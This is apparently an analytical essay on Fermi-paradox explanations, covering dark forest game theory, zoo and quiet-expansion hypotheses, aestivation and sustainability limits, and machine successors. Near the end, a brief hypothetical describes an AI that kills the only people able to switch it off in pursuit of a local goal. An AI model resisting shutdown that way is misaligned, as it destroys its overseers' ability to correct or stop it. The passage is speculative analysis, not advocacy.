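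To support the dark forest argument, Naudé describes a game in which Earth decides whether to broadcast, and an alien listener then decides whether to reply, stay silent or strike. A strike destroys Earth and benefits the alien by averting a future attack. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The alien therefore strikes if Earth broadcasts, so Earth should keep quiet. But the conclusion is already built into the payoffs, since contact brings no benefit, a strike always works and has no downside for the alien, and nobody else is watching.

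Naudé also concedes that the argument may rest on projecting human habits onto machines. Humans evolved to fear strangers, and an AI without that history might prefer to cooperate or keep its distance. Even if the first alien we meet is an AGI, we can't infer that it will be hostile. Naudé nevertheless recommends developing AI faster as protection against hostile aliens. Nobody has observed such a threat, and faster development would hasten a danger that the paper itself describes as one of the most feared.

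### When a strike pays

A more realistic calculation includes the costs that this game leaves out. When a strong civilization finds a weak one, let p be the chance that the weak one becomes dangerous and L the loss if it does. Let c be the cost of striking, q the chance that a third party notices, and R the loss from the third party's response. Striking is better if

pL > c + qR.

Suppose L and R are both 1, meaning the loss of everything, with p = 0.01 and c = 0.000001. The expected loss from waiting is 0.01. If q = 0.001, the expected loss from striking is 0.001001, about a tenth as much, so the civilization should strike. If q = 0.02, the expected loss from striking is 0.020001, about twice the loss from waiting, so it should not strike. When c is this small and both losses are total, the decision depends almost entirely on whether p is greater than q.

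Nobody knows either number, but q may not be small. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) quotes a formula that Janne Korhonen published in 2013. An attacker goes unpunished only if it has identified its target, hits it, destroys it completely and has no unseen neighbor that responds. An attacker that is 95% sure of each of these four conditions has a 0.95⁴ = 81% chance of escaping punishment and a 19% chance of being punished. Accepting that risk to remove a 1% threat would be foolish.

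The inequality also treats p as fixed, although a civilization may be dangerous only because it expects an attack. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) models this with two equally strong civilizations that have found each other, where s is the chance that a strike succeeds and r is the chance that the other side strikes. A civilization that waits is destroyed with probability rs. One that strikes is destroyed if its strike fails and the counterstrike succeeds, which has probability (1 − s)s. If a strike takes almost no resources, striking is therefore safer when r > 1 − s. When strikes succeed 90% of the time, a civilization is safer striking if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 10%. When strikes succeed half the time, that threshold rises to 50%.

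This game has two stable outcomes. If strikes are likely enough to succeed, each side should strike when it expects the other to. But if few civilizations are hostile to begin with, each should hold back when it expects the other to, and both survive. So the chain of suspicion doesn't always end in war. Ou finds the case for hiding much stronger, because it requires only that some civilizations are hostile, that broadcasting makes discovery more likely, and that extinction is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of contact.

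Equals hold back because they fear retaliation, but a much weaker civilization can't retaliate dangerously. Ou also simulated civilizations of unequal and growing strength that learn from the strikes they see. Civilizations with no built-in hostility struck 68% of those they found that were at least five times smaller than themselves, 1% of their peers and none that were larger. Overall, they struck 36% of the civilizations they found, and the rate was about the same when Ou removed the hostile civilizations. It fell to 1% when an attacker lost 5% as much by striking as it would by going extinct, instead of 0.05%, and to 14% when each strike had a 60% chance of exposing the attacker. These results support the inequality's emphasis on c and q, and suggest that a strong civilization can destroy a weak one without being hostile to it.

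Moral scruples can also deter attacks. Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated a strong civilization that a weaker one might soon overtake. Attacks arrived instantly and always destroyed a weaker target. When attacking carried no penalty, the strong civilization always attacked. When attacking carried a moral penalty equal to a tenth of the loss from its own destruction, and it knew that the other side had the same scruples and chose rationally, it never attacked. When it thought there was a 50% chance that the other side had no scruples, it attacked up to about 23% of the time. The margin of error is nearly 25 percentage points, so the figure means little, but it is plausible that even a civilization that dislikes killing might attack if it doubts that others share its scruples.

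In Kuusela and Roy's model, every civilization knows where the others are. Similarly, ten of the 16 treatments Dam examined assume a fixed list of players. Dam asks what happens when a civilization can't be sure it has found everyone, and tests this on a case that strongly favors striking, in which a neighbor is certain to attack at every opportunity. The civilization has a 90% chance of surviving each period if nobody attacks it. The neighbor's attacks succeed 99% of the time, and the civilization's own strikes succeed 90% of the time. Of three periods, the civilization is alive at the start of 2.63 on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

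Dam proves that, whatever else the civilization believes about unseen parties, striking remains the better choice here only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5%. Above that, some beliefs about what they would do favor doing nothing. The threshold is below 50% for every course of action, and for this example it falls to 3.9% over about 200 periods. The same objection applies to arguments for restraint that ignore unseen parties, since those parties may help a striker as well as punish it. Dam constructs a case in which a strike draws in a weak attacker, whose arrival leads a strong attacker to look elsewhere. R in the inequality could therefore be negative.

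A large number of third parties does not necessarily protect a planet either. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) models many civilizations that can each destroy a newly revealed planet anonymously. All of them want it destroyed, but each would rather another carried out the strike. As their number grows, each one's chance of striking shrinks towards zero, but the chance that at least one strikes approaches 1 − c/v, where c is what a civilization loses by striking and v is the value it places on the planet's destruction. If c is 1% of v, the planet has about a 99% chance of being destroyed when there are many civilizations.

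### Two billion years in plain view

Earth's history is a test of how early any killers strike. Life has kept more than traces of oxygen in the air for about two billion years, and a civilization with good enough telescopes could have detected it from far away. That is roughly 200 times as long as a killer traveling at 0.01c would need to reach Earth from anywhere in the Galaxy. Life on Earth has gone through mass extinctions in that time but has never been wiped out.

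If nearby killers sterilized every living planet, Earth probably wouldn't have survived, although only planets that escaped could have observers to notice this. The inequality suggests why killers might wait for a civilization to appear. If one living planet in a million produces a civilization, and 1% of civilizations become dangerous, then p is 0.00000001 for a planet of microbes. With the invented figures above, a strike wouldn't be worthwhile even if nobody was watching.

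A policy of striking at the first sign of radio or industry has been tested much less. Humans have been broadcasting for about a century. If a killer's weapons move at 0.1c, a killer d light-years away would hit us 11d years after our first broadcast, so only killers within about nine light-years could have hit us by now. Counting from the start of heavy industry, about 200 years ago, doubles that distance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *dark forest theories* points out that humanity isn't trying to hide, and may one day build something as conspicuous as a Dyson sphere. In Ou's simulation, the newcomers also start out broadcasting, and typically only 13% of them survive their first 100 time steps.

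The same delay is a problem for attackers. A strike from 1,000 light-years away would arrive 11,000 years after the first broadcast, by which time the target might have spread to other stars. Attackers could avoid the delay by keeping a machine in every planetary system, but one in ours would have detected our radio almost immediately. Since it hasn't acted, either it isn't there or it is waiting for something more threatening than radio.

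A civilization that kills to prevent rivals judges weaker agents by the threat they pose. It has no need for its victims' planet and could leave the whole system otherwise untouched. It would have no reason to attack a civilization that it knew would stay harmless, and it might spare a dangerous one if others were watching. Under displacement, by contrast, nothing the inhabitants do makes a difference unless they can resist.

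## Leaving weaker civilizations alone

A power that could destroy young civilizations could also choose to leave them alone. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John Ball proposed that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and has set our region aside as a wilderness area or zoo. The animals in a perfect zoo would not know they had keepers, so under this hypothesis we should expect to see no sign of other civilizations.

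Based on the history of Earth, Ball expected most civilizations that fall behind to end up "engulfed and destroyed, tamed, or perhaps assimilated" (quoted in Felton, 2022, *The Laboratory Hypothesis*). The most advanced civilizations would then control the universe, and our fate would depend on how they used that control. Humans already set aside nature reserves and leave some isolated peoples alone, and Ball thought more advanced beings might do the same.

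Advanced civilizations might have a reason to keep their distance from weaker ones. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Ball (1985) borrows Kuiper and Morris's argument that full contact would end our own development by giving us a superior civilization's knowledge. Ball preferred research to being a "perpetual pupil" and thought both sides would probably be better off without open contact.

Ball also took seriously the possibility that other civilizations know about us and ignore us because we pose no threat and have nothing they want. Ball reasoned that if a civilization could easily destroy us and hasn't, we must be worth more to it alive, or at least do little harm to whatever it is doing. But an indifferent civilization would have no reason to hold back if it ever found a use for the Earth.

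### The zoo or nobody

*Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations* (Crawford and Schulze-Makuch, 2024) concludes that other technological civilizations are either extremely rare in the Galaxy or deliberately hiding from us. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) explains why possibilities between these two seem unlikely. The Galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average. If technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, other civilizations should have an average head start of 2.5 billion years on us.

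Suppose, optimistically, that one technological civilization arises in the Galaxy every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 exist today, the nearest is probably several thousand light-years away, and radio searches could easily have missed it. But about 10 billion would have arisen over the Galaxy's history, or about one for every ten stars. Surely a few of those civilizations would have come here, yet none took over the Earth. Crawford thinks deliberate hiding is the most plausible way to reconcile a Galaxy full of civilizations with billions of years of undisturbed evolution.

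Crawford nevertheless doubts that there is a zoo, because there is no reason to expect many separate civilizations to keep the same rules. Crawford's argument for "the zoo hypothesis or nothing" therefore mostly supports the second option, that technological civilizations are rare, probably because one or more of the biological steps towards technology is very unlikely.

The zoo hypothesis also has to explain why nobody settled the Earth before there was anyone to hide from. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) objects that visitors would have had no reason to hide from microbes, dinosaurs, fish and trees, and that the hypothesis puts humans at the center of the universe. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) describes the physicist Amri Wandel's proposal that aliens may care mainly about technological societies, and so would need to hide for only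 a few thousand years, or even a few hundred. Many civilizations could more easily keep an agreement for that long, but the proposal makes the original problem worse, because such an agreement would not have protected the Earth during the previous four billion years. For the hypothesis to work, the aliens must value living planets in general, including those with only microbes.

Hiding would also be difficult. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch point out that the keepers would have to conceal their waste heat and all their other inhabited planets. They would also produce debris, which Crawford suggests looking for in lunar soil. Starlight pushes micron-sized specks of metal out of a planetary system, and even a careful keeper might be unable to keep them from reaching ours.

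*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) separates a testable zoo hypothesis, in which small machines sit unnoticed in places like the asteroid belt, from an untestable one, in which an advanced civilization conceals itself on purpose. It dismisses the untestable version as a distraction. Ball had conceded from the start that we could refute the zoo hypothesis by finding aliens who weren't hiding, but that no observation could confirm it.

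### Expanders who change little

Ball said little about how the keepers came to control our region. The philosopher Magnus Vinding fills this gap in *Silent cosmic rulers* (2024) by altering the grabby aliens model. His "quiet expansionist" aliens spread as widely as grabby civilizations, but they make no clearly visible changes to the space they hold, and they let life and civilizations arise in it. They step in only to stop a newcomer from developing technology and power that rival their own.

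Observers like us could therefore arise in occupied space and see nothing unusual, which the grabby aliens model rules out. The aliens could already be here and have long experience with civilizations at our stage. Vinding does not claim this is true, but he thinks people tend to round small probabilities down to zero. He thinks this scenario would deserve attention even if it had only a 10 percent chance of being right, assuming aliens expand at all. He also argues that it would make observers like us more common, which counts in its favor under some disputed rules of reasoning.

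Vinding offers internal coordination as one reason a civilization might take control of so much space and leave it looking empty. If a civilization spreads over many stars, its branches may develop different values and end up fighting each other. Vinding suggests that it could lower this risk by keeping its presence thin and dispersed, presumably because no branch would then have the resources to break away.

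Quiet expanders might also be hiding from one another, and uncertainty about whether others are hostile could be reason enough. Hiding is somewhat at odds with tolerating newcomers, whose broadcasts may draw attention to the whole region. But a commenter on the forum post *Hidden universal expansion* suggests that cutting off a noisy young civilization could itself tell distant listeners where to look, so a hidden ruler might do better to let it keep broadcasting.

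The quiet could also result from a truce. Advanced civilizations may realize that they can avoid large-scale conflict if nobody builds aggressively, and that anyone who does will face a larger coalition. Vinding loosely compares this to how states generally don't seize international waters. But states can detect a seizure within hours and respond within days. A coalition member 1,000 light-years away would need 1,000 years to learn of a violation and, at half the speed of light, another 2,000 years to arrive. The truce is more believable if its members already keep machines in one another's neighborhoods.

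Vinding has developed furthest the idea that advanced civilizations might leave weaker ones alone to learn from them. *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures* assumes that technology eventually reaches physical limits. A civilization at those limits has little left to learn about engineering, but it may one day meet others whose machines are as good as its own. It would badly want to know what they are like and whether they tend to fight or cooperate. By watching young civilizations grow up nearby, it can estimate how the distant ones turned out, and aggressive expansion could destroy this evidence. Vinding also appealed to this motive in an earlier essay, *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* (2023), which argues that silent aliens near Earth are more plausible than people usually admit.

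Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* gives this motive some independent support. It argues that an extraterrestrial civilization would share certain instrumental goals with other intelligent agents, whatever it ultimately wanted, and that the two main ones for an advanced civilization would be self-preservation and information.

The wish to learn would also explain why quiet expanders leave lifeless systems alone. A young civilization that saw a thousand dimmed stars would probably develop differently from one that believed it was alone, so the observers would be studying their own influence. But this motive weakens as an expander observes more civilizations. After watching a million of them grow up, it would learn little from the next one and may prefer to take that civilization's raw materials.

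Vinding replies to the objection that the motive is implausible by saying that these reasons can operate together, and that much more advanced agents may have others we haven't thought of. He is right that the objection is not decisive. But unknown motives could lead to loud expansion just as easily as to quiet expansion, so only the motives he names can support his model.

### What the protected are denied

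In Vinding's model, an older civilization leaves a younger one alone only while the younger one stays weak. As the younger one nears the limits of technology, the older one should take a growing interest in it and learn what it can before it has to "permanently halt" the younger one's development. Vinding estimates that humanity could reach the physical limits of computing within about 250 years if current growth continues. If an older civilization is quietly ruling here, it might have to act fairly soon.

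Vinding does not specify how a quiet ruler would act. It could sabotage a few key machines, confine us to the Solar System, or kill us. It has the same worry as the preemptive killers of the dark forest, and may differ from them only in waiting longer and using milder methods. Even under the mildest methods, a civilization that kept its planet, people and culture would lose nearly everything it could have become elsewhere.

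Other versions of the zoo hypothesis are more generous. According to Centauri Dreams, Brin considered the possibility that observers leave planets alone while their species develop, and are waiting for us to become mature enough to join a galactic "club". Crawford thinks "nursery" would be a better name than "zoo" for this idea. Brin's observers expect us to mature, whereas Vinding's rulers can never let the civilizations under their control do so. Ball also mentioned a harsher alternative, which he found "morbid and grotesque", in which we are part of a laboratory experiment. We would survive in that case too, for as long as the experimenters needed us.

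A policy of not interfering also means not helping. Vinding remarks that it would be bad news to learn that a superpower was watching the Earth and doing nothing to prevent even the most gratuitous suffering. If the keepers want an undisturbed natural history, they must also let plagues and famines happen.

Silence need not indicate restraint. *Hidden universal expansion* considers an expander that conceals itself only until it has surrounded everyone in its path. With a century of warning, we might launch escape ships at a good fraction of the speed of light, and over billions of years of flight our descendants could develop weapons against their pursuers. The expander therefore delays its visible engineering until nobody can escape. Until then, the civilizations it was surrounding would see exactly what they would see if it were leaving them alone, as in the zoo hypothesis.

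Quiet expanders might also change their policy later. Vinding suggests this in reply to the objection that his model, unlike the grabby one, does not explain why humanity appeared so early. He doubts that we are early, but adds that quiet expanders might stop new life from arising once they met other expanders. They would then have less reason to hide or leave resources unused, and the weaker civilizations in their territory would lose their protection because of a conflict between expanders.

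### Protecting only complex life

Agents don't have to choose between protecting everything and taking everything, but *Colonialism in space*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that they might. It describes "good" explorers, who build small outposts and protect any system where intelligent life might arise, and "evil" explorers, who take most of the resources for themselves. The post argues that a mixture of the two is probably unstable and that there doesn't seem to be a third option.

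A commenter proposed that explorers could take every system that has no life, or where life has not yet reached a stage like the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared on Earth. They would protect systems with complex many-celled life. If one system in 10,000 has such life, this policy gives them 99.99 percent of all systems, and they can still study the most interesting organisms. The commenter added that the explorers should choose a different threshold if complex life turned out to be common. The threshold would then depend partly on how many systems the explorers would have to give up, so a species could lose its protection because too many others like it existed.

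The Cambrian explosion happened about 540 million years ago. Under this rule, the Earth would have been open to settlers for roughly the first 88 percent of its history, and we would exist only because nobody came during those four billion years. The rule also does little to explain why we see no signs of other civilizations. Explorers who took all the lifeless systems would leave visibly altered stars across the Galaxy, unless they hid their works or used very little energy. A restrained agent would explain both the untouched Earth and the lack of visible activity only if it also left lifeless matter alone, and concern for living beings gives it no reason to do that.

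### One dissenter is enough

A single message or spacecraft would end Earth's isolation. The zoo hypothesis therefore risks the monocultural fallacy, because it requires every civilization able to reach us, and every faction within each one, to obey the rule against contact. Wright and colleagues argue that defenders of the hypothesis can't avoid this problem by supposing that only a few spacefaring species ever arose, because that concedes Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare.

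The movement of the stars makes agreement harder still. Stars orbit the center of the Galaxy at different rates, so the Earth's neighbors change over time, as Brin pointed out decades ago. Even if the civilizations nearest to us today are scrupulous, others will have been close enough to interfere in the past.

Vinding replies that an advanced civilization may be very good at keeping itself stable, and that the strategic reasons for staying quiet may convince every faction. If a few dissenters tried to leave, a much larger force could chase them, though *Hidden universal expansion* warns that pursuers might never catch ships that are nearly as fast. A ruler with machines at every star would not have to chase anyone, because the machines could meet the dissenters wherever they stopped. Enforcement is therefore harder at the frontier than deep inside the ruler's territory.

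Vinding's model does not require all other civilizations to be quiet, since quiet and grabby ones could each hold their own regions. He also thinks quiet civilizations might become numerous enough to suppress any grabby one that emerges, although he accepts that enough grabby ones could suppress the quiet ones. Some critics doubt that quiet expanders could keep up with louder ones.

### Could one culture cover the Galaxy?

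The best hope for a common rule may be that the first civilization taught it to the others. *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence* (Hair, 2011) draws civilizations' arrival times from a bell curve, which places few of them in the early tail, and finds that the first might be alone in the Galaxy for up to 300 million years. That civilization could then guide each newcomer towards its own customs.

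Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objected that Hair had left out distance. A civilization can pass on its customs only if its signals arrive before the newcomer has developed customs of its own. For two civilizations that arise a time t apart and a distance d apart, Forgan calculated

H = (ct)² − d²,

where c is the speed of light. If H is negative, the newcomer becomes able to listen before the signal arrives. For example, a civilization that arises 20,000 light-years away and 10,000 years later grows up without hearing anything. If it arises 30,000 years later, the signal gets there first.

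Forgan scattered between 100 and 10,000 civilizations at random over a ring around the center of the Galaxy and followed the chain from each to the next. H kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain broke repeatedly. A more realistic simulation of stars and planets gave the same result. Even when civilizations were so rare that the gaps between them reached about 300 million years, the chain broke at least once in each of the 30 runs.

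A broken link matters less if some older civilization is still around to teach the newcomer. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, therefore counted how many separate groups would form. The model covers the region between about 20,000 and 33,000 light-years from the center of the Galaxy. The first civilization to arise leads a group, and others join if its signals reach them before they can listen and while both civilizations still exist. The earliest civilization left out then leads its own group, and this repeats until every civilization belongs to one. Forgan ran the model 30 times for each choice of settings.

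When civilizations lasted 100,000 years on average and their arrival times had a standard deviation of 100 million years, each civilization formed its own group unless there were more than about 300 civilizations. With a standard deviation of only 1 million years and more than 1,000 civilizations, the number of groups fell to about three, give or take one. In the runs with 500 civilizations, they formed a single group only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average. Overall, however, Forgan concludes that the whole Galaxy would share one culture only if all civilizations lasted much longer than a million years and arose quite close together in time. He considers such close timing unlikely, since something would have to synchronize evolution on planets tens of thousands of light-years apart.

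If Forgan is right, we might live in the territory of a group that leaves young civilizations alone, but its neighbors would not be obliged to respect its wishes. Groups can also merge, and their customs can change as new members join.

Forgan reports that the number of groups stays fairly large even when one very long-lived civilization exists among many short-lived ones. This is probably because the longest-lived civilization is not always the earliest. Light takes about 65,000 years to cross the widest part of the modeled region, so a lasting civilization that arose millions of years before the rest could reach all of them in time. The simulations are good evidence that short-lived civilizations would not gradually come to agree by talking to one another, but much weaker evidence against a single early and durable power.

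Such a power could also use force, which the simulations leave out. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch refer to the engineer Ronald Bracewell's idea of a "pre-emptive civilization" that came first and imposed its rules on all later ones. If it had the Galaxy to itself for even 10 million years, it could have machines waiting at every star when the next civilization appeared. The machines might keep enforcing the rules after their makers had died out, if their instructions survived billions of years of copying. This answers the charge of monocultural fallacy, because only one culture would have to choose restraint, and it could force the rest to comply.

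Forgan allows for this possibility too. He concludes that if a shared rule does protect the Earth, somebody most likely imposed it by political or military means, perhaps against the wishes of the other civilizations. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) relays the objection that a civilization under attack will fight back, and that the fighting will be extensive if it already holds many star systems. A ruler could avoid this by acting while its rivals were still confined to one planet, but its protection of weak civilizations would then depend on stopping every one of them from becoming strong.

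An early start helps less over larger distances. Vinding suggests that the first expander in a region could impose quiet on a volume a billion light-years across or more. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a frontier moving at half the speed of light needs 2 billion years to travel a billion light-years. Suppose a loud civilization arises 800 million light-years from the quiet expander's home, a billion years after the expansion began. It would have 600 million years to build before the frontier arrived, and its light would travel well ahead of any attempt to stop it. A quiet ruler of the Milky Way could therefore explain why nobody has disturbed the Earth, but not why other galaxies also look natural. That would require loud civilizations to be rare there too, or other quiet rulers to have reached them first.

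## Powerful agents that stay small

If powerful agents seldom wanted to spread, or couldn't keep spreading for long, that could explain the silence without anyone suppressing loud civilizations. Such agents would rarely meet weaker ones from elsewhere, so we could learn nothing from the silence about how they would treat those they did meet, or how they treat whoever shares their home.

### Growth that cannot last

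Hart expected other civilizations to settle the Galaxy as humans settled the Earth. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, reply that human growth may not last. Populations that grew exponentially have often exhausted their resources and then shrunk, as probably happened on Easter Island. Others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have grown slowly and are just as intelligent. If exponential growth is unsustainable everywhere, fast-growing civilizations will slow down or collapse. The empty sky is then evidence only against civilizations that keep growing exponentially.

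Settling other stars only postpones the problem. Suppose a civilization's demand for resources grows by 1% a year and it expands at 10% of the speed of light. After 1,000 years it has reached the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light-years, and its demand has grown 21,000-fold. After 2,000 years it has eight times as many stars, but its demand has grown more than 400 million-fold. Even if it expanded at nearly the speed of light, its resources could not keep up with its demand for long.

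But a civilization can limit its demand at home and still send out ships. Wiley discusses this possibility in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. The paradox remains if growth continues at the frontier and stops only in the older settlements. Slow expansion would also resolve the paradox only if it were extremely slow. A frontier that has not crossed the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years in 5 billion years must have advanced by less than one light-year every 50,000 years on average, about a third of the speed of Voyager 1.

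Colonies might also lose interest in expanding. In *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, Gros drops the assumption that colonies inherit their founders' ambitions and lets each society switch between expanding and stagnating. In the simplest case, stagnant societies never resume expanding. Let g be the rate at which an expanding society founds new ones, d the rate at which expanding societies die out, and s the rate at which they stagnate. If g is greater than d + s, the number of expanding societies grows until the Galaxy is full. If g is smaller, each line of colonies eventually ends. If each expanding society founds 0.9 new ones on average, a single civilization leads to an average of ten, including itself.

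Gros's full model also lets stagnant societies revive, which makes the silence harder to explain. If stagnant societies never die and always revive eventually, the number of societies grows whenever expanding ones found colonies faster than they die (g > d), however quickly they lose interest in expanding. Long pauses would only slow this growth, and the Galaxy has had billions of years. So if g > d, Gros's explanation works only if many stagnant societies die before they revive.

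A slow-growing civilization may still take resources from weaker neighbors, because sustainability only limits how much it takes. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that shortages often drive migration and can lead to violent conflict, so a weak civilization beside a fast-growing one may be in the most danger just before the fast-growing one collapses. They also allow that a civilization might have filled the whole Galaxy and then collapsed, leaving ruins we haven't found. Such a civilization would have reached the Earth while it was still strong. Since life here has continued without a break, this explanation works only if the civilization also showed restraint before it collapsed.

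### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilization might also be quiet because it is saving its energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilizations are aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season. They assume that almost any goal benefits from more computation, whether the civilization wants knowledge or as many happy minds as possible. If computation will take far less energy in the distant future, it makes sense to wait.

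The reason it might become cheaper is Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing a bit, the smallest unit of information. When a computer resets a bit to zero, it loses the record of what the bit was before. Entropy, roughly the amount of disorder, must then increase somewhere else. If the computer gets rid of that entropy as heat into surroundings at temperature T, the cost is at least

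E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Halving the temperature halves the cost.

The coldest surroundings available everywhere are the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now about 2.7 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). Erasing a bit of information and releasing the heat into this radiation takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. The radiation cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will be colder than the roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins that the accelerating expansion itself creates, which will then be the minimum temperature. A joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today, so the mass-energy of the Earth alone could power more computation than the mass-energy of the entire observable universe could now.

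Computers can avoid most of this energy use by working reversibly, without discarding information. But they still make occasional errors, and correcting an error erases information. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that even the most efficient civilization will eventually use up its energy. It might wake long before the temperature reaches its minimum, because after about 270 billion years, at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin, further cooling no longer makes errors rarer. Waiting until then would still multiply the available computation by several hundred million. A civilization that can pause itself would experience the wait as an instant.

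Before their long sleep, these civilizations expand and claim territory, because the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry matter out of their reach. Some might be content to wait at home, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that this would not stop others from expanding, and they might take the sleepers' resources. The hypothesis therefore requires sleepers to keep control of their territory.

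That requirement determines how sleepers treat weaker agents. A sleeper could stop newcomers from arising in its territory, but then we would not exist. Otherwise, it has to limit how far their technology develops or eventually bring them into its own civilization. A young species might flourish for millions of years without noticing any of this, but it could never freely use the resources around it, because the sleeper has already set them aside.

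The members of a sleeping civilization are in a similar position. A single group that wakes early and starts using energy could ruin the plan, so the hypothesis assumes that civilizations have largely solved their internal coordination problems. Perhaps everyone agrees to wait, but if they don't, someone has to make the others sleep.

Aestivation would have some visible effects. Stars turn less than a thousandth of their mass into energy, so a dormant agent loses little by letting them shine. It has more reason to prevent black holes from forming, since they now permanently remove about 2.5% of the ordinary matter going into new stars. It could do so by breaking up gas clouds before they form stars more than 25 times as massive as the Sun, which would leave the galaxies it controls with unusually few heavy, blue stars. The Milky Way still has such stars, including Eta Carinae, so either nobody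 here is preventing them or any dormant agents accept the loss.

### Why waiting may gain nothing

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) identify a more serious problem with the physics. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, they argue that a civilization can put its entropy into any system that is not yet in equilibrium, not just the background radiation, and that today's universe is full of such systems.

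Suppose a civilization has a hot object and a cold one. It can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, and use the engine to clear its computer's memory by moving the entropy into the cold object. This works until the two objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the sky. The civilization loses nothing by doing this now, provided it keeps the heat from leaking into space.

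Sandberg and colleagues had in effect assumed an energy store that can do a great deal of work but can't take in entropy. A civilization with only such a store would benefit from waiting. Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting would also benefit a civilization that controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it all to a single temperature. Such a civilization could get more work only from the temperature difference between its warm matter and the cooling sky. It would gain a lot by waiting and using the whole difference at once, but almost nothing by using it at every small drop in temperature. Halving the size of the drops doubles their number, but each drop then yields only a quarter as many erasures, so the total approaches zero as the drops get smaller.

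But while any matter remained unclaimed, even that civilization could instead build an insulated container from it, trap some of the cold background radiation inside, and treat this as a new cold object. The cooling of the universe therefore gives it an extra reason to seize matter, including matter that would otherwise be useless.

The rebuttal uses a simplified model that leaves out much of what happens to radiation in an expanding universe, and Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic model might undermine both sides. Still, the rebuttal removes the main reason to expect a computing civilization to be asleep now. The stars we can see are losing heat to cold space, which such a civilization would want to stop, so nobody has taken full control of them.

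The rebuttal reverses the implication for weaker agents. A sleeper might leave its neighbors' planets alone for hundreds of billions of years, but a civilization that accepts the rebuttal has reason to take control of those planets and start using them as soon as it can.

### Turning inward

John Smart's transcension hypothesis offers another reason for advanced civilizations to stay small. As the economist Sergey Ivliev summarizes it in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, they move towards ever denser and more efficient computation instead of spreading outward. Such a civilization would be no threat to strangers around other stars, but it might be one to anyone living near its computer. An agent could use little of the Galaxy's energy and still take all the sunlight that its makers' crops depend on. Ivliev objects that a civilization can compute at home and still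 send a few backups elsewhere, in case a local disaster destroys the computer.

### Machines with no urge to spread

The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that if most old civilizations consist of machines, they may lack motives that biological species inherited. Rees and Livio expect machines to overtake humans within a century or two and then perhaps last for billions of years. If other planets follow the same course, we are very unlikely to detect a civilization during its brief biological phase. Natural selection favored creatures that competed successfully, but it would not shape the machines that came after them, so these machines "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and might live quiet, contemplative lives.

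"Need not" is a much weaker claim than "will not", and explaining the silence requires something closer to "will not". Rees and Livio also think we won't be able to understand the machines' motives. If they're right, we can't assume the machines are contemplative. The machines might prefer zero gravity because it makes huge structures easier to build, and Rees and Livio suggest looking for such structures, including Dyson spheres.

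Walton, an Earth scientist, doubts that machines can escape natural selection. In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, Walton points out that evolution needs only variation, inheritance and a non-random process that favors some variants over others. Machines that copy themselves from star to star would have all three. They would have to adapt to local materials, and signals between distant groups would take too long to keep every copy the same. Walton concludes that an AI could avoid evolution only by never expanding.

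This is a good objection to the idea that machines could expand and remain free of selection. It is less damaging to Rees and Livio's hermits, because an AI that never leaves home avoids the process Walton describes. But for their explanation to work, every AI that could have reached us has to stay at home. Once one starts to spread, selection may favor the copies that spread fastest.

Walton also finds it contrived that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its makers but have no interest in expanding afterwards. Whether it is contrived depends on why the AI killed them. An AI that wanted ever more resources would probably go on to expand. One with a small, local goal might kill the only people able to switch it off and then have no further reason for violence. Its planet would look as quiet to astronomers elsewhere as one where the makers and their machines lived happily together. It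 is harder to believe that this would happen on every planet where an AI killed its makers.

### Advisers without vanity

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested in May 2026 that AI might keep civilizations small by giving them good advice. In Ivliev's account of the argument, civilizations become so complex that they leave more and more strategic decisions to AI. A rational AI would see little point in expanding across the Galaxy if people mainly wanted prestige or romance from it. *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Tomaswick, 2026) adds conquest to the motives the AI would reject.

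Popov's suggestion has an advantage over most explanations from motive, because it would partly answer the charge of monocultural fallacy. If advanced civilizations all come to rely on similar advisers, they could all make the same choice without ever having met. But a rational adviser only rejects projects that don't serve the goals it works for. If a civilization wants more minds, more computation or a lower risk of extinction, good advice might be to expand.

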